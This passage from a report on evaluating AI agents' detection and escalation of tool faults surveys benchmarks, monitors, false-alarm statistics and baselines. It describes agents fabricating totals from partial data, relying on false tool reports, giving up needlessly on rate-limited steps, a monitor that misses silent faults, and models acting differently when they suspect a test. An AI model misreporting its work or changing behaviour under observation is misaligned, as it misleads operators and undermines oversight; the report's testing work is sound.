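| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one case, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported a total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. If a test counted only correct answers, denied permission would rank as by far the worst fault, even though agents usually admitted that they couldn't get the data. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because Kaynar and colleagues included 84 runs, out of the 307 where this fault was triggered, in which the result contained nothing to cut or change.

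They also tried a stronger model as a monitor, which stepped in after errors and checked the final answer against the tool results. It cut fabrications from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent for partial data. Partial data comes without an error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Its final check didn't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

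#### Does reasoning help an agent notice?

The results of the two studies seem to conflict on this. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated results as problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often.

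One possible explanation is that Kraishan's judge counted only what an agent said. A reasoning model that noticed a bad result and tried something else without mentioning it would count as having missed it, which would explain why these models seemed to notice less but change course more. The difference may also be real, but it comes from only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models often failed to make its tool calls properly. Recording mentions and changes of course separately at least makes the discrepancy visible.

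### Evidence that arrives in time

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents discovered that information was false before relying on it. It used only faults that an agent could uncover in time through ordinary tool calls, because an agent can't heed evidence it never receives. The tests covered customer service for a shop and an airline, with five models including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

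In one test, the airline's system reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by reopening the reservation. The table groups the 141 runs by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation. The run counts are calculated from the percentages that He and colleagues report.

| Agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
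| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Afterward | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Overall, agents relied on the false report in 72 percent of runs, but most of them had no contradicting evidence when it mattered. Among those that did, 30 percent relied on the report. The models differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and went wrong once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and went wrong every time. A trigger that responds to contradictions could not have helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro here, but a rule requiring the agent to reopen every record after a change could have.

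Agents can also fail to act on an error when the evidence is in plain view. In another test, He and colleagues changed a return flight's date to one before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, but all five models used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

### Detection, delay and cases handled alone

A tester can summarize a trigger by its *detection rate*, the share of faulty runs in which it fires because of the fault, and its *false alarm rate* on fault-free steps or runs. Neither rate measures whether the trigger fires soon enough, so the tester can also record its *delay*, the number of steps from the first visible sign of trouble to the alarm. If the false row count appears at step 12 and the agent commits the update at step 14, an alarm at step 15 has a delay of three steps and is too late.

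An average delay can hide late alarms, so a test should also report how often the alarm came before the action it was meant to prevent. Runs with no alarm should count as misses. Otherwise, a trigger that fires quickly in the easy half of the cases and never in the rest would have a short average delay.

A test should also count late corrections separately. In the airline test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late had dropped the false claim by the end of the run. Scoring only the last message would count these runs as successes, even though the agent had already acted on the claim or told the customer about it.

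The most useful summary for an operator is often the error rate among the cases the agent handles alone. The table shows this rate for the worked example from the cost rule, where a detector flagged 585 of 10,000 inputs and the slow path erred 1 percent of the time.

| Rule | Handled alone | Error rate when alone | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 10,000 | 1.49% | 149 |
| Escalate 585 at random | 9,415 | 1.49% | 146 |
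| Escalate what the detector flags | 9,415 | 1.05% | 105 |
| Always escalate | 0 | – | 100 |

The detector gets 90 percent of the benefit of checking everything while checking less than 6 percent of the inputs. A different threshold would give a different row, and plotting the error rate against the share of inputs the agent handles alone, for every threshold, gives a curve. Operators can then compare two detectors' error rates at the share of inputs they have the capacity to check.

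When a task is scored rather than marked right or wrong, the equivalent curve plots average return against the share of steps on which the agent gets help. In YRC-Bench, Danesh and colleagues condense such results into a single score. When the cases are separate, asking at random gives a straight line from never asking to always asking, and a detector is useful only if its curve lies above that line. In a task with many steps, asking at random can do better than the line, as it did in CoinRun.

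### False alarms in a 200-step task

A false alarm rate that sounds low for one step can be far too high for a long task. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So 87 percent of flawless runs would be interrupted, twice per run on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, the rate per step has to be

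1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.00026,

or about 0.026 percent, which is one false alarm in 3,900 steps.

Such a strict threshold misses more contradictory results. Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve, and contradictory results score three standard deviations higher on average than ordinary ones. A threshold with a 1 percent false alarm rate catches about 75 percent of the contradictory results, while one with a 0.026 percent rate catches about 32 percent. It may be better to keep the looser threshold and follow each alarm with a quick second check, such as repeating a query, before the agent interrupts anyone.

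In real tasks, steps are not independent. An agent that works on the same unusual table for ten steps may set off the detector at all ten or at none. If the 200 steps consist of 20 such blocks, the chance of any false alarm falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The average is still two alarms per run, but they come in bursts of ten, and an operator could treat each burst as one alarm.

Dependence between steps can also make a false alarm more likely during a run. If the detector fires only on one routine step that occurs twice in every 200-step task, its rate is still 1 percent per step, but it interrupts every run. However, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, so a rate of 0.025 percent per step keeps it at or below 5 percent over 200 steps, however the steps depend on each other.

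Misses depend on one another too. If a detector had an independent 50 percent chance of catching an error at each of five steps, it would catch the error 97 percent of the time. But if the detector misses the error because the agent has misunderstood the table, it will probably miss it at all five steps.

Counting whole tasks, as in the calibration method described earlier, avoids these problems. If 59 independent, fault-free tasks run without an alarm, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of such tasks will trigger an alarm.

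### When good detection doesn't improve the task

A failure detector is useful only if the agent's response to an alarm improves the result. Suppose an agent fails at 30 of 100 tasks, and a detector catches 80 percent of these failures as they develop but raises false alarms on 20 percent of the other tasks. The agent has to stop and rethink after each alarm.

- The detector catches 24 failing runs. If rethinking rescues a quarter of them, the agent gains 6 tasks.
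- It also interrupts 14 runs that would have succeeded. If rethinking derails 40 percent of those, the agent loses between 5 and 6 tasks.

A detector with respectable scores therefore yields almost no gain. Even a perfect detector would gain only 7.5 tasks, because rethinking fixes only a quarter of the failures. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar limit. Perfect prediction would have added at most 4 to 8 percentage points there, because correcting an agent partway through a task has drawbacks.

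A detector, like a probe, can also score well just by recognizing hard tasks. If an agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, a detector that recognizes the hard ones predicts failure perfectly, but telling the agent to try again achieves nothing. The same detector would be valuable if its alarm went to a person who can solve the hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging each alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

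### Was it the trigger or the extra turn?

A test needs at least three baselines: never escalating, always escalating, and escalating at random at the same rate as the agent. In CoinRun, most of the detectors did no better than random requests, which would have gone unnoticed without the random baseline. A fairer random baseline also keeps the number of requests in each task the same and varies only their timing.

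These comparisons don't show whether an improvement comes from the trigger or from the extra computation. An agent that gets a second attempt will often do better even if there was no good reason to give it one. So the test should also include an agent that uses the same total computation without the trigger, for example by reasoning a little longer at every step or by making the same number of attempts.

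Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, shows how much this can matter. Gupta's agents had to file reports in a private copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, while some of the tools failed. In one experiment, the system could give an agent another turn, either with advice on which steps were missing or with a neutral message to continue with the task. These are the successes of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in 144 runs per condition:

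| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Basic system | 44 |
| With one automatic retry | 72 |
| With a possible extra turn and a neutral message | 93 |
| With a possible extra turn and advice | 89 |

The advice seems to double the success rate compared with the basic system, but it has no effect compared with the neutral message. The neutral message does convey some information, since an agent that receives it can infer that its work isn't finished. The agent never received the message in 14 of the 49 runs where the neutral condition succeeded and the basic system didn't, so part of the difference between those two conditions must have another cause.

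In Gupta's main experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded 57.4 percent of the time with the advice and 65.7 percent with the neutral message. In all 20 cases where only the neutral message led to success, a tool had temporarily refused requests because it had received too many. The agents that got the advice made no further tool calls and reported that they couldn't finish, perhaps because they had been advised to report any step that remained blocked. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none. A later version of the advice, which also passed on information about what the tools had done, raised the number of correct results from 142 to 161 out of 192 runs.

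The main experiment also shows that a large number of runs can provide little evidence. Its 1,944 planned runs covered only nine tasks, which were variations on three kinds of incident. If the nine tasks count as independent, the p-value for the harm to GPT-4o mini is about 0.016. If only the three kinds of incident count as independent, it is 0.25, the lowest value this test can give with three groups.

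### Surprises that test the wrong thing

Engländer and colleagues deliberately made their planted solutions obvious. An agent that ignores a file labeled as the solution will probably miss subtler clues too, but one that opens it may do so only because of the label. A tester can learn more by varying the size of the surprise. For the database agent, the false count could be 210, 400 or 40,000. The detection rate at each count would show how large the error must be before the agent notices, and the rate at 210 would show whether it also stops for differences that don't matter.

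The test setup can reveal the fault to the agent. MCP-Injector, the tool behind *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), marks its false responses with a special header to guard against misuse. A tester has to make sure the agent never reads such a mark. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for programs that diagnose faults from an agent's logs, removes injection markers and fault labels before giving the program the logs. It also compares the logs with a fault-free run to confirm that the fault still left a trace.

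Instructions can also bias the result. Kraishan instructed agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have discouraged them from stopping.

#### Leakage into training data

Researchers usually publish their tests so that others can repeat them. Kraishan released the tasks and the full record of every run, and Kaynar and colleagues released their tasks and annotated runs. Developers may then train new models on this material, deliberately or not. A model trained on hundreds of runs in which a table was missing half its rows could learn to count rows in that benchmark without becoming more careful elsewhere.

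Some benchmarks return the same false response to every model, which makes the comparison fair but the faults easy to memorize. To reduce this risk, testers can keep some tasks private or generate new values and positions for the faults each time. If a model does much better on the published faults than on new ones of the same kind, a likely reason is that the published ones leaked into its training data.

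#### Models that expect a fault

A model that suspects a test may look for problems it would otherwise overlook. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect could be. It tested nine models on 400 tasks, with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested how to recover. The table shows success rates for two of the models when a fault affected a single tool call.

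| | No fault | Error message | Error message, warned | Wrong output | Wrong output, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

When a tool silently gave a wrong output, Gemini 3.1 Pro did more than six times as well with the warning as without it. If a model guesses that it is in a test and behaves as if someone had warned it, its score will overstate how well it does in real use. Zhu and colleagues didn't use the warning on tasks without faults, so their results don't show whether it also made models distrust good outputs.

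A milder instruction may have no effect. Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed wrong values about as often as before (59.6 against 60.6 percent).

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become less careful. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models carried on because they mistook real systems for part of an exercise. If an agent thinks nothing is at stake in a test, it may ignore a warning it would act on in real use, and its score would then understate how reliably it escalates.

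Testers can make an agent less likely to suspect a test by hiding a few faults among many ordinary tasks, since an agent that finds something broken in every task has good reason to expect more faults. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare runs with and without them. Because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, it also helps to compare the test results with how the same agent reacts to similar faults that occur naturally in real use.
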